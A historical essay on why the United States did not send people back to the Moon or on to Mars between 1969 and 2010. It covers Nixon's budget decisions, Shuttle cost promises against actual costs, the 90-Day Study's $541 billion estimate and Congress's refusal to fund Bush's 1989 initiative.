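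| Option II | First module in 1977 | Later than in Option I | 1986 | $4 billion for two years, $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s |
| Option III | First module in 1977 | Later than in Option I | No date | $4 billion for two years, then a peak of $5.7 billion in 1976 |
| Low level (rejected) | None | None | None | Falling to $2–3 billion |

Options II and III differed only in whether they set a date for Mars, so the rise to nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s came mainly from keeping the 1986 mission. The 1976 peak came from developing the station and the Shuttle at the same time, since each would need about $1 billion a year at its height. Developing one after the other would hold spending to $4–5 billion.

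The low-level programme funded robotic missions but ended crewed flight once NASA had used up its Apollo hardware. The group believed that only ending crewed flight could greatly reduce NASA's budget over the long term. Crewed flight needs factories, test sites, control rooms and skilled teams however rarely anyone flies, so spreading out the missions raises the cost of each one. Very infrequent flights could also be less safe. The group therefore did not offer a small, cheap programme of lunar flights.

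Agnew and Paine wrote separate letters advising Nixon to choose Option II, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*. By mid-September, Paine, the head of NASA, was therefore asking for a Mars mission in 1986 rather than on the earlier date von Braun had presented six weeks before. Nixon's press secretary announced that the President agreed with the group in rejecting both extremes, but Nixon did not choose any of the three remaining options.

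The Space Task Group as a whole asked only for a Mars landing before 2000, and one of its options set no date for Mars. Nixon could have accepted its central recommendation without spending anything on Mars for years. Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, writes that the group recommended an effort to prepare for sending Americans to Mars in the 1980s, which fits Agnew's and Paine's letters but not the recommendation of the whole group.

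### From Paine's $4.5 billion to $3.27 billion

Mayo thought accepting even that much was risky. On 25 September he warned Nixon that the group had probably underestimated its costs by a wide margin, and that all three options required large budget increases. Because the report was now public, endorsing any option would commit the President to those increases. Mayo's staff had already raised a more basic objection in an internal paper. They wrote that nobody was prepared to stop crewed flight, yet no crewed project could compete with robotic spacecraft on what it returned for its cost. They thought the main contribution of each crewed flight was to prepare the way for more crewed flights.

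Nixon had made controlling inflation the first aim of his budget for fiscal year 1971, which began in July 1970. In Heppenheimer's account, Paine asked for $4.5 billion for NASA in October 1969. The Bureau of the Budget offered $3.35 billion in November, and Mayo then raised the offer to $3.7 billion, the same as the year before. Paine appealed to Nixon in December. He said NASA could keep the Saturn V in production for $4.075 billion, or suspend production and start work on a station and a Shuttle for $3.935 billion. Nixon kept the budget at $3.7 billion.

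In January 1970 his aides concluded that NASA could manage on less and reduced the figure to $3.53 billion. Cuts across the government then took it to $3.33 billion. Congress appropriated $3.27 billion, more than a quarter below Paine's request.

On 4 January 1970, during these cuts, NASA cancelled Apollo 20, the first planned landing to be dropped, so that its Saturn V could launch Skylab, a small space station made from Apollo hardware. Compton's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, records that George Low, Paine's deputy, denied rumours that NASA would cancel four flights and said that doing so would "waste the investment we have made". On 13 January Paine announced that Saturn V production would end with the fifteenth rocket and that about 50,000 of the 190,000 people working for NASA and its contractors would lose their jobs.

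The Saturn V factories had been on standby since Webb's refusal in August 1968, although Logsdon attributes the end of production to Nixon's decisions. The January announcement removed the prospect of restarting the factories and left the nuclear engine, which the Saturn V was to have launched, with no way into space.

### Nixon's statement and his reasons

Nixon published his space policy on 7 March 1970. He said the United States would "eventually" send people to Mars, but gave no date or funding. Two other passages mattered more in practice. He wanted space activity to continue "day in and day out, year in and year out" rather than as a series of crash programmes. He also wanted space spending to take its place within "a rigorous system of national priorities".

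Logsdon calls this the Nixon space doctrine. Under Kennedy and, at first, Johnson, Apollo had formal priority over most other civilian work. Under Nixon's policy, NASA had to compete for money every year with housing, health and everything else, and he gave it low priority. NASA's share of the budget fell fastest under Johnson, but Logsdon attributes that to Johnson postponing the decision about the agency's future that Nixon later made.

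Logsdon finds several motives for Nixon's refusal. Nixon did not want to seem to take money from social programmes to pay for "spectacular crash programs out in space". He told Paine in January 1970 that the polls and the people he talked to favoured cuts. Now that the United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, he saw little further benefit abroad from spaceflight, and in December 1969 he said he saw no need to go to the Moon six more times. Clay Whitehead, the White House aide who followed NASA most closely, said that nobody had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push the space programme.

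None of these reasons depended on a Mars flight being impossible. The budget staff's doubts about NASA's dates and costs strengthened the case for refusing, but Nixon would have had the same political reasons to refuse a plan with sound estimates.

### Cancelled landings and the Shuttle alone

In the spring of 1970 NASA's allies in Congress found that they could defend the Shuttle and the station only by denying any connection with Mars. Joseph Karth, who chaired a House subcommittee on space, moved to cut all funding for both, calling them a "back door" to a Mars programme that would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. His opponents replied that the bill contained nothing for a crewed flight to Mars, which was true because budget cuts had removed that funding. Karth's amendment failed in a 53 to 53 tie. In July a similar motion failed in the Senate by 32 votes to 28.

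Karth was right about how the plan worked. Mueller and von Braun had designed the Shuttle and the station to serve a Mars expedition as well as work closer to home, hoping this would make Mars cheaper to add later. But the link to Mars made Congress suspicious of every vehicle, and supporters had to disown the Mars goal to keep the Shuttle and the station.

On 2 September 1970 Paine cancelled two more lunar landings, a third of the six flights for which NASA still had equipment. Congress had just cut another $64 million from NASA's budget, and the cancellations saved $42 million of that in the first year. Heppenheimer puts the full saving at $800 million over several years, about 3 per cent of the nearly $24 billion that Apollo had already cost. NASA itself chose what to cut, and Paine cut Apollo to protect the Shuttle and station studies.

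By the summer of 1971, Nixon was urging his staff to find a way to cancel Apollo 16 and 17 as well. He had lost interest in the flights, and the near-disaster of Apollo 13 in April 1970 had made him worry about the risk to crews. He changed his mind, and both missions flew in 1972.

Mars planning continued on a very small scale until February 1971, when engineers at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston completed a design for a 570-day expedition in 1987 or 1988. Its single ship would have used chemical engines instead of nuclear ones and relied on Shuttle hardware for launch. Assembling and fueling the ship would have taken 71 launches of the Shuttle's reusable booster. Portree calls the design NASA's last formal plan for people on Mars until the 1980s.

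By then the Shuttle had a new justification. In March 1970 the President's Science Advisory Committee had praised its economic and military promise, citing an estimate of $5 million a flight, about 1 per cent of the cost of a Saturn V. In October Low offered a political argument, which Logsdon thinks was the winning one. A Shuttle would let the country keep flying astronauts without committing to a major new goal. Nixon could avoid both a Mars programme and the blame for ending American human spaceflight.

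Alexander Flax, who chaired a panel that reviewed the Shuttle for the White House, reported in October 1971 that most of its members doubted the programme could succeed without a long-term national commitment like the one behind Apollo, and that no such commitment was in sight. He also thought it a bad sign that NASA would be developing such a large and risky vehicle under a fixed budget ceiling. Nixon announced his approval of the Shuttle on 5 January 1972, but he approved no station for it to supply, no tug or nuclear stage to carry its cargo onward, and no lunar base. The Space Task Group had recommended the Shuttle as the first part of a transport system reaching to the Moon and eventually Mars, but the Shuttle alone could go only to low Earth orbit.

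### Whether Nixon chose well

Logsdon accepts that Nixon may have judged public opinion correctly. Polls taken after Apollo 11 found that more people opposed a Mars programme than supported it. The reaction in Congress is stronger evidence, because some of it came from NASA's usual supporters. Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Senate space committee and had protected the nuclear rocket for years, said in July 1969 that this was not the time to commit to Mars. His House counterpart, George Miller, wanted to wait five or perhaps ten years. Olin Teague, one of NASA's most forceful defenders, said in 1970 that a member could vote to kill the whole space programme and "you won't get one letter". Scientists were no keener, and the retiring president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said the country should not aim to send people to Mars "now or ever".

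Most Americans also opposed the cost of a Moon landing in 1961, but Kennedy went ahead because he thought the contest with the Soviet Union required it. Anyone who faults Nixon for following public opinion therefore has to explain why he should have tried to lead it. The race was over, and the Space Task Group admitted that it could not put a dollar value on some of the benefits it listed, such as national self-esteem.

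Giving up the Moon is harder to defend than refusing Mars. NASA had built the Saturn V and its launch facilities expecting to use them for many years, but the unused rockets became museum exhibits, as Logsdon describes. Heppenheimer calls the waste of the cancelled flights inconceivable unless one understands that Congress valued Apollo for prestige, which the first landings had already secured.

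Keeping the capability would still have been expensive. In January 1969 the Task Force on Space estimated that continuing with Saturn V equipment after 1975, at two launches a year, would cost about $1.2 billion annually. That is more than a third of what Congress gave NASA for fiscal year 1971, and the estimate included no new crewed vehicles. The Task Force advised against it. The Space Task Group also argued against simply using what Apollo had built, because it thought NASA would lose its skills without new technology to develop. In the alternatives he set out in December 1969, Paine was willing to stop the Saturn V to start the Shuttle and station.

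The evidence therefore supports Nixon's judgement on Mars more than the cancellation of the last landings, which saved little compared with what the country had already spent. But those landings would not have preserved the ability to send crews to the Moon. Under the schedule of January 1970, the last Apollo crews would have flown in 1974, and NASA would then have run out of Saturn Vs. To continue, the government had to pay for a sixteenth Saturn V. Webb turned that down in 1968, and Nixon declined to fund further production in December 1969, when only two crews had landed.

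## The Space Shuttle years, 1972 to 1989

Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972. It could reach only low Earth orbit, but its supporters hoped it would make flights cheap enough to make stations, lunar bases and Mars expeditions affordable later. They expected about 50 flights a year at $7.7 million each. The Shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, at about $1.5 billion a flight counting all the programme's spending. Even so, official bodies and outside enthusiasts continued to propose Moon bases and Mars landings, with later dates.

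### Why NASA wanted a cheap vehicle first

Each Saturn V flew once, and only the crew's capsule came back. NASA's *Space Shuttle* (1972), a fact sheet issued a month after Nixon's decision, pointed out that nobody throws away an airliner after its first trip from Washington to Los Angeles. If a reusable vehicle cut the cost of reaching orbit, any project needing many launches would become cheaper. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, Mueller was aiming for $1 million to $2.5 million a flight in October 1969. NASA's Mars design of February 1971 needed 71 launches. At $7.7 million each and 50 flights a year, they would have cost about $550 million and taken less than eighteen months.

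By 1971, however, NASA had neither a Mars expedition nor a station for the Shuttle to supply. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA instead argued that the Shuttle would pay for itself if it launched every American civilian, commercial and military satellite.

That argument depended on the Department of Defense, which demanded a 60-foot cargo bay and the ability to return to a West Coast base after a single polar orbit. Because the Earth turns during that orbit, the Shuttle would have to glide 1,100 miles east on its way down, which required large delta wings and a stronger heat shield. With the military's support, planners could project 50 flights a year.

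### The economic case of 1972

NASA hired a consulting firm, Mathematica, to test the argument. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) compared the cost of the same space programme with the Shuttle and with ordinary rockets. They used two forecasts of demand for 1979 to 1990, 514 flights and 624 flights, or about 43 and 52 a year. For each, they calculated the largest initial investment that the later savings could justify if money had to earn 10 per cent a year after inflation. The limits were $10.2 billion for the lower forecast and $13.9 billion for the higher. They estimated the actual investment at $7.5 billion, including five orbiters, two launch sites and the space tug. The Shuttle would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year.

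Most of the expected savings came from satellites. In NASA's worked example of about 500 missions, the Shuttle would reduce launch costs from $11.0 billion to $5.8 billion and satellite costs from $29.8 billion to $22.6 billion. Crews would repair satellites in orbit or bring them back to Earth for reuse, and designers could use heavier, cheaper parts. By early 1986, Shuttle crews had retrieved two stranded communications satellites and repaired another.

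Heiss and Morgenstern found that the Shuttle would also save money on some large lunar and planetary programmes. They left those savings out of their basic conclusions because it was very uncertain whether the United States would adopt any such programme. The study that justified the Shuttle therefore did not assume that it would lead to missions to the Moon or Mars.

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office were sceptical of NASA's demand forecast. Their *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) records that NASA raised its planned number of flights from 581 to 779 in little more than a year, which helped raise the claimed saving from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. The auditors thought the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the vehicles, and warned that fewer launches would make each one more expensive. They also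 questioned NASA's assumption that it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. Two orbiters were lost in the first 113 flights, killing fourteen people.

### Promise and performance

| Measure | Promised | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 50, or 30 to 40 in NASA's fact sheet | 9 in 1985, the busiest year; between 4 and 5 on average |
| Cost of a flight, in 1971 dollars | $7.7 million, or $10–13 million with solid-fuel boosters | $53 million in 1985 |
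| Time to prepare an orbiter for its next flight | 10 working days | 67 days on average at the end of 1985 |
| Development cost, in 1971 dollars | $5.15 billion | $5.9 billion |

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared operating costs after allowing for inflation and found that a flight in 1985, the year with the most flights, cost seven times the promised $7.7 million. NASA had quoted that price for liquid-fuel boosters and then chose solid-fuel ones. The cost was four to five times its estimate for solid boosters. The best-known comparison makes the failure look larger because it uses mismatched figures. In Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), the policy analyst Roger Pielke compares an early promise of about $15 million a launch with an actual cost of $1.5 billion. The first figure is a marginal cost in early-1970s dollars, while the second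 is in 2010 dollars and includes development.

Developing the Shuttle cost only 15 per cent more than NASA had estimated. The White House budget office had capped development spending, and NASA stayed near the cap partly by accepting higher running costs later. According to the figures Heiss and Morgenstern used, a fully reusable Shuttle would have needed an initial investment of $12.8 billion and cost $4.6 million a flight. NASA chose a version with a throwaway fuel tank and solid boosters, which cost less to develop and more to fly. The choice made sense for an agency that had to survive the budgets of the 1970s, but it weakened the original reason for building a reusable vehicle.

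### How fixed costs raise the price of each flight

The Space Task Group had warned in 1969 that each crewed flight would cost more if flights were infrequent, because much of the spending is fixed. The average cost of a flight is *m* + *F*/*n*, where *F* is the yearly fixed cost, *n* is the number of flights in a year, and *m* is the marginal cost of a flight, which for the Shuttle included fuel and a new tank.

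Hanushek (1985), deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, gave a Senate subcommittee figures that fit this formula exactly. In 1982 dollars, he put the marginal cost at $42 million per flight and the average operating cost at $84 million per flight if NASA flew 24 times a year. The difference of $42 million per flight was the fixed share, which came to about $1 billion a year. In the table, the rows for 24, 18 and 12 flights contain his averages, and the other two rows are calculated with the same formula.

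| Flights a year | Share of fixed operating costs | Average operating cost | Average cost including all investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $20 million | $62 million | $94 million |
| 24 | $42 million | $84 million | $150 million |
| 18 | $56 million | $98 million | $186 million |
| 12 | $84 million | $126 million | $258 million |
| 5 | $202 million | $244 million | $560 million |

Cutting the number of flights from 24 to 12 raises the operating cost of each flight by half. But the original target of $7.7 million per flight is about $20 million in 1985 prices, and the marginal cost alone was more than twice that. On these figures, the Shuttle would have missed its target even with 50 flights a year.

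Hanushek had assumed that operating costs would be half fixed and half variable at 24 flights a year. At the lower flight rates of the 1990s, most of the cost was fixed. According to GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993), NASA put the average cost of a flight at $413.5 million but expected to save only $44.4 million by dropping one. About 90 per cent of the operating cost went on maintaining the ability to fly eight or nine times a year.

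The yearly figures in *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke 2011) show that the programme's spending depended little on how often the Shuttle flew. In 2010 dollars, the programme cost $4.1 billion in 1997, when NASA flew eight missions, and $3.9 billion in 1999, when it flew three. The cost per flight therefore rose from about $520 million to $1.3 billion. In 2004, after the Columbia accident, the programme cost $5 billion even though the Shuttle did not fly that year.

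High prices also drove away customers who could have filled more flights. To compete with Europe's Ariane rocket, NASA offered commercial launches at $42 million, less than a third of their cost. NASA was still trying to reach 24 flights a year when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that schedule pressure had led managers to accept parts that performed below specification. The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months. President Reagan ended the Shuttle's commercial satellite launches, and the Department of Defense moved nearly all its satellites to other rockets. The 1972 economic case for the Shuttle had relied on both groups of customers.

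The shuttle's first years of operation were a much better guide to later costs than the original studies. In 1992 Pielke and his colleague Rad Byerly had eight years of flights to work from, a record that did not exist in 1972. They predicted an average cost of about $800 million a flight for 1991 to 2010, and the actual figure was about $1 billion. They overestimated both the number of flights (eight a year instead of 4.7) and annual spending ($6.2 billion instead of $4.7 billion), and the two errors partly cancelled out.

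For a Mars mission, the Shuttle's low flight rate mattered as much as its cost. The 1971 design required 71 launches, which would have taken up every Shuttle flight for almost eight years at the 1985 rate of nine a year. They would have cost about $10 billion at 1985 prices.

### What happened to the Saturn V

NASA gave up the Saturn V long before it knew what the Shuttle would cost, and returning to the Saturn V became harder each year. When nobody orders a rocket, the manufacturer clears the production line and scraps or converts the tools, while suppliers stop making the special parts. Welders and test engineers retire or change jobs, taking with them adjustments they never wrote down. At the Michoud plant in New Orleans, where Boeing had built the Saturn V's first stage, Martin Marietta made fuel tanks for the Shuttle. NASA also rebuilt the Apollo launch pads for the Shuttle. No American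 flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981.

One of the Shuttle designs that Heiss and Morgenstern compared would have kept part of the Saturn V in use. It included a reusable version of the rocket's first stage, with the same F-1 engines, that would fly back after launch. The design was one of the more cost-effective options, but it needed a larger initial investment than the one NASA chose.

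Much of the knowledge needed to build the F-1 engine disappeared with its production line. Five F-1s, burning kerosene and liquid oxygen, had lifted each Saturn V off the pad. Around 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center took apart a stored F-1 to find out whether an updated version could power the boosters of a new Moon rocket. NASA still had the plans, contrary to a popular story, but workers had built each engine largely by hand, and the drawings did not record every change they made. The team scanned the parts to make a computer model of the engine as built. In January 2013 they test-fired its gas generator, the small burner that drives the fuel pumps.

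So the knowledge could be recovered, at least for one engine, but this took new research forty years after the last Moon flight. Rebuilding a complete Saturn V would have required the same work on thousands of other parts, many from suppliers that no longer existed.

### New dates for the Moon and Mars

Ambitious forecasts continued to assume cheap spaceflight even while the Shuttle was failing to provide it. In 1974, seven years before the first Shuttle flight, the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill published *The Colonization of Space* in *Physics Today*. He proposed that people live and farm inside large cylinders that rotated to simulate gravity. Builders would use mostly lunar material, thrown into space by an electromagnetic launcher, because lifting everything from Earth would cost far too much. O'Neill gave 1988 as the earliest date for a first settlement of 10,000 people and 2008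 for one that might hold millions. He was estimating what engineers could do if somebody paid for the work. His dates also required a mining base on the Moon during the 1980s, which no government had agreed to build.

Congress then asked for a long-term plan, and Reagan appointed a commission under Thomas Paine, the former head of NASA. The National Commission on Space's *Pioneering the Space Frontier* (1986) appeared four months after the Challenger accident. It set out a fifty-year programme, with a return to the Moon by 2005 to set up an outpost and a landing on Mars by 2015. That Mars date was 29 years later than the 1986 target Paine had recommended to Nixon in September 1969.

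Unlike many forecasters of the 1960s, the commissioners stated their conditions. They wanted space spending to stay at a small but steady share of the national budget, and they considered low-cost access to space necessary for an affordable programme. They expected the Shuttle's successors to provide that access, which repeated the reasoning of 1969 with a different vehicle.

The National Commission on Space based its optimism mainly on the history of aviation. In 1935 half a million people a year crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and almost nobody expected to fly. Fifty years later more than 25 million a year flew across. The commission predicted that space travel would become as safe and cheap for its members' grandchildren as jet travel was for the members themselves. But aircraft builders had far more practice than rocket builders. Manufacturers built more than a million aircraft in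 the first fifty years of flight, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, while the world launched just over 4,500 rockets towards orbit in the 46 years after Sputnik. Aircraft designers could also raise speeds gradually and stop to fix problems, whereas an orbital rocket has to exceed about 17,500 miles an hour on its first flight.

NASA asked Sally Ride, the first American woman in space, for a shorter list of options. In *Leadership and America's Future in Space* (1987), known as the Ride Report, she described four possible programmes, two of which would send people beyond low Earth orbit. One would return astronauts to the Moon around 2000 and have up to thirty people working there by 2010. The other would send crews on three quick round trips to Mars early in the twenty-first century, so that the country could commit by 2010 to an outpost there. Ride advised against rushing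 to Mars and thought a return to the Moon should come first.

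## Two failed restarts, 1989 to 2010

The commissions of the 1980s could only make recommendations, but two presidents then made a return to the Moon and a flight to Mars official policy. Neither attempt sent anyone beyond low Earth orbit. George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative in July 1989, and Congress refused to pay even for the early research. His son, George W. Bush, announced the Vision for Space Exploration in January 2004. Congress supported it, and NASA spent about $9 billion on the resulting programme, Constellation, before President Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010.

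### The speech of 20 July 1989

Bush spoke at the National Air and Space Museum in Washington on the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing. He wanted the United States to complete Space Station Freedom, which NASA was designing for low Earth orbit, during the 1990s, then return to the Moon "to stay", and later send people to Mars. He described this as "a long-range, continuing commitment" rather than a ten-year plan like Apollo, and he gave no dates or budget. He left Vice President Dan Quayle, who led the newly revived White House National Space Council, to work out the money, people and time it would need.

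Bush said that a crisis had sped things up in 1961, but that now there was only an opportunity. *Mars Wars* (Hogan 2007), a NASA-published history of the initiative, concludes that the administration's real motive was to give NASA a direction it lacked.

The White House prepared the announcement in less than four months, mostly in secret, to have it ready for the anniversary. Quayle's staff informed key members of Congress but did not ask them what they would support. Democrats controlled both houses, and Bush had told Congress that reducing the budget deficit was his top priority. That same month a House committee was planning to cut more than $1 billion from NASA's next appropriation. Senator Al Gore, who chaired the subcommittee on space, called the proposal "a daydream". In a Gallup poll soon afterwards, only 27 per cent of Americans wanted to spend more on space.

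### NASA's plan and its price

Bush didn't mention a price in his speech. According to Day (2004), in *Aiming for Mars, grounded on Earth*, NASA had finished a 25-page preliminary cost estimate two weeks earlier, and someone leaked it to Congress and the press on the day of the speech. The estimate was about $400 billion over thirty years, including a 50 per cent reserve.

Day thinks NASA's estimate was high because the agency was proposing to do so much. He rejects a popular story that engineers in Houston first estimated $100 billion, that one official doubled this as a precaution, and that another doubled it again without knowing about the first increase. The estimate listed individual projects, and the prices of several matched figures NASA had reported before, such as about $5 billion for bringing samples back from Mars. When NASA later studied the plan more thoroughly, the total went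 up.

A week after the speech, NASA's administrator, Richard Truly, asked Aaron Cohen, director of the Johnson Space Center, to turn Bush's goals into a plan within about three months. About 450 people worked on the plan, which became known as the 90-Day Study. They relied on NASA's work from the previous five years and assumed that the new programme would use both the Shuttle and Freedom.

Each lunar mission would begin with two or three launches to the station. A transfer vehicle would carry the crew from there to lunar orbit, where they would board a separate lander. Cargo flights would deliver the first living quarters, and lunar soil piled on top would protect the crew from radiation. An inflatable habitat for up to twelve people would follow.

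The Mars missions would also start from the station. Two vehicles would brake separately in the Martian atmosphere and meet in orbit, and four people would then land. A round trip would take about 500 days with up to 100 on Mars, or about 1,000 days with about 600 there. NASA was again proposing a station, a lunar base and a Mars expedition in that order, as Mueller and von Braun had in 1969.

Cohen's team offered five "reference approaches", but these were mainly different timetables for the same design. Approach A would return people to the Moon in 2001 and begin 600-day visits to Mars in 2018. Approach B moved the first Mars landing forward to 2011. Approach E had a smaller lunar outpost and delayed a permanent outpost on Mars until 2027. NASA's *Cost Summary* (1989) gives prices for A and E, in billions of 1991 dollars:

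| Cost item | Approach A | Approach E |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing a lunar outpost | 100 | 98 |
| Enlarging and running it to 2025 | 208 | 137 |
| Establishing a Mars outpost | 158 | 160 |
| Enlarging and running it to 2025 | 75 | 76 |
| **Total** | **541** | **471** |

Establishing the two outposts would cost $258 billion under either approach. Under approach A, expanding and operating them would cost another $283 billion, more than half the total. Most of the famous price was therefore for a sustained capability, which Apollo had never tried to provide.

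NASA's estimators fitted equations to the costs of past projects and used them to predict the costs of new ones. For rockets and spacecraft, the main input was mass, adjusted for complexity. The estimators did not explicitly assume that new technology would make the programme cheaper than earlier ones. They also included reserves of about 55 per cent for errors and changes of plan. If they calculated the reserves as a percentage of the base estimate, as is usual, roughly $190 billion of the $541 billion was reserve.

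After the Shuttle, it was sensible to estimate from experience rather than from hopes about a new vehicle. But Cohen's team considered the budget last, and Day calls the result a shopping list of everything NASA's centres wanted. It included a $10 billion crane to unload cargo on the Moon. The plan also required 14 Shuttle flights a year, when NASA had never managed more than nine. NASA's annual budget would have had to double from about $15 billion to $30 billion by 2000 and stay there for another 25 years.

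Quayle's staff knew that the price would kill the initiative and asked NASA to keep it out of the public report. NASA stated in its covering letter that the study contained no estimate of total mission cost, and put the cost tables in a separate document. But by March 1990, members of Congress were publicly questioning Truly about the $541 billion. In 2004 Day found that journalists were still quoting figures of $400 billion to $550 billion, often as the cost of going to Mars, although the Mars part of approach A came to $233 billion.

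### The search for a cheaper plan

The study shocked the Space Council. Its executive secretary, Mark Albrecht, said he had asked Cohen for "plenty of alternatives", including a very cheap one. Cohen remembered being asked for options, but not for ones at very different prices. NASA's leaders took Bush's speech as their instructions and believed that no clever design would save much money unless the White House gave up either the lunar base or Mars.

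The White House itself had also made the plan more expensive. NASA's planners calculated that one member of a crew of seven might not return. Douglas O'Handley, who worked on exploration at NASA, recalled Council staff replying that they wanted "seven out and seven back". Hogan thinks this demand raised costs enormously.

In November 1989 the Council gave its members a rival plan by Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Wood proposed to reach Mars within ten years for $10 billion, using inflatable spacecraft and living quarters. One calculation put the chance of a death during the flights at 10 per cent. Wood had no record of building affordable spacecraft, and Day sees no reason to believe his price. A former Council staff member later admitted that they had used the plan to frighten NASA.

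Quayle also asked for an outside review of NASA's work, which the National Research Council published in March 1990 as *Human exploration of space*. Hogan reports that the reviewers thought NASA had been too cautious about new technology and needed to offer more options. They also asked how fast the programme should go, how large it should be and how much long-term support it would have, questions that only the White House could answer.

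The most influential alternative was Mars Direct, which Robert Zubrin and David Baker, engineers at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, presented in June 1990. Their spacecraft would fly directly from Earth to the surface of Mars, without stopping at a space station or meeting another craft in orbit. The return vehicle would make its methane and oxygen propellant on Mars, using hydrogen brought from Earth and carbon dioxide from the Martian atmosphere.

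Leaving Earth without propellant for the return journey would save a great deal of weight, because a ship that carries it needs still more propellant to get it to Mars. A Mars Direct crew could also stay on the surface for up to 555 days, compared with 30 on the first expedition NASA planned.

Zubrin and Baker estimated the cost at $20 billion, a twentieth of the figure usually quoted for NASA's plan. Much of the difference came from leaving out the station and the lunar base. According to Day, most of the ideas came from earlier NASA research, and Martin Marietta had started the project to win contracts under the initiative. The estimate therefore came from people trying to sell the plan, and it relied on a fuel plant that nobody had tested on Mars.

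NASA also invited proposals from the public. The Synthesis Group, a panel led by Thomas Stafford, a retired Air Force general who had commanded Apollo 10, assessed the best of them. In June 1991 it described four programmes, each with a different emphasis: Mars, science, a permanent lunar presence, or the use of lunar resources. All four needed a rocket about as powerful as the Saturn V, and the panel favoured nuclear engines for the flight to Mars. It proposed returning to the Moon by 2005 but gave no cost estimate. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that some analysts expected a cost of $500 billion or more.

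Logsdon said at the time that the panel had confirmed NASA's argument that there were few good new ideas it hadn't considered. That is partly true. Stafford's group found no technology that would make a large programme cheap, but NASA could still have proposed a smaller one. In 1992 it did, and the estimates from these years show how much the price depended on the goal:

| Plan | Goal | Estimated cost |
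|---|---|---|
| 90-Day Study, approach A (1989) | Outposts on the Moon and Mars, operating to 2025 | $541 billion |
| Wood (1989) | People on Mars within ten years | $10 billion |
| Mars Direct (1990) | Mars expeditions without a station or lunar base | $20 billion |
| First Lunar Outpost (1992) | Four people on the Moon for 45 days | About $25 billion |
| Human Lunar Return (1995–96) | A lunar landing by 2001 | $4.17 billion, at least doubled by launch costs |

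NASA abandoned the last of these five designs in 1996. Nobody built any of them, so all the cost estimates remain untested. The lowest estimates are the most doubtful, because they came from designs that cut safety margins or relied on methods no space programme had used.

### Congress refuses the money

For fiscal year 1991, Bush asked for $15.1 billion for NASA, 24 per cent more than the year before. Only about $300 million was new money for the initiative. On 1 May 1990 he invited congressional leaders to the White House for a meeting on space policy, where Quayle assured them that the administration wanted money for research, not approval for a whole new programme. Ten days later, at Texas A&I University, Bush set a date for the first time, calling for an American flag on Mars by 2019. He said "Thirty years is a long time" when reporters asked how he would pay for it.

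In June a House committee voted to increase NASA's budget by $2.1 billion but cut every item it could connect with the initiative, $329 million in all. The largest cut was $154 million for Pathfinder, a research programme begun under Reagan, and the committee refused even the $37 million for mission studies. Bob Traxler, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA, explained, "We didn't have the money."

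That same week NASA revealed that the new Hubble Space Telescope had a faulty mirror, and soon afterwards it grounded the Shuttle fleet because of hydrogen leaks. Both problems hurt the agency's reputation, but the House committee was cutting the initiative's funds before either problem could have had much effect. The Senate also refused to fund the initiative, arguing that planning for Mars was premature without a reliable source of revenue. In November, Congress authorised $21 million for mission studies, the only funding the initiative ever received, according to Hogan.

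Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, then led a general review of the space programme. In December 1990 his committee kept Mars as a distant goal but recommended that NASA "go as you pay", taking each step only when there was money for it. The White House forced Truly out in February 1992, partly because he had put the Shuttle and the station ahead of the President's plan. Bush lost the election that November, and the initiative had ended by 1993. President Clinton's space policy of 1996 did not include human exploration beyond Earth orbit.

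### Whether a better process would have saved it

Hogan mostly blames how the White House and NASA made their decisions. The Council gave NASA no written limits on cost, failed to organise a competition for ideas at the start, and left Congress out. It did not issue proper guidance until February 1990, when people had already made up their minds because of the $500 billion figure. NASA's leaders made matters worse by offering a single expensive design although they knew about the deficit. Hogan argues that a cheaper plan might have won approval, and disagrees with writers who think the budget made failure inevitable.

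The record gives some support to both views. Day also thinks the First Lunar Outpost would have had a better chance if NASA had proposed it in 1989. But Congress had refused about $330 million for studies and technology, not hundreds of billions for bases. Stephen Kohashi, who worked for the Senate's appropriators, recalled that nobody wanted another new programme "no matter how modest the initial price", because NASA could barely pay for the station and other projects already under way.

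Hogan could reply that by then everyone saw a small first payment as the start of a $500 billion bill. But Bush's speech had promised permanent settlement, so this was also a fair reading of the speech. A better process could have produced a more modest goal with a better chance of approval, but it is much less likely that any process could have got Congress to fund the goal Bush announced. Hogan concedes that earlier consultation might not have produced enough support.

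### The Vision for Space Exploration and Constellation

On 14 January 2004, less than a year after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, George W. Bush announced a new plan. NASA would finish the International Space Station, the successor to Freedom, and retire the Shuttle by 2010. A new spacecraft would carry its first crew by 2014, and people would return to the Moon by 2020. They would later go to Mars, but the plan set no date for that.

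This time the President said where the first money would come from. Of the $12 billion he promised over five years, $11 billion would come from other parts of NASA's budget and $1 billion would be new. A month later, Day noted that NASA had started from what it could expect to receive, whereas in 1989 it had started from what it wanted. Its leaders also accepted that the Shuttle and the station would have to end to make room for exploration. Day thought it was still unclear when ending them would free up money and whether Congress would let NASA spend it on exploration.

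Congress authorised exploration goals in 2005 under a Republican majority and again in 2008 under a Democratic one, as the House Science Committee later noted. The elder Bush's initiative never had this kind of support.

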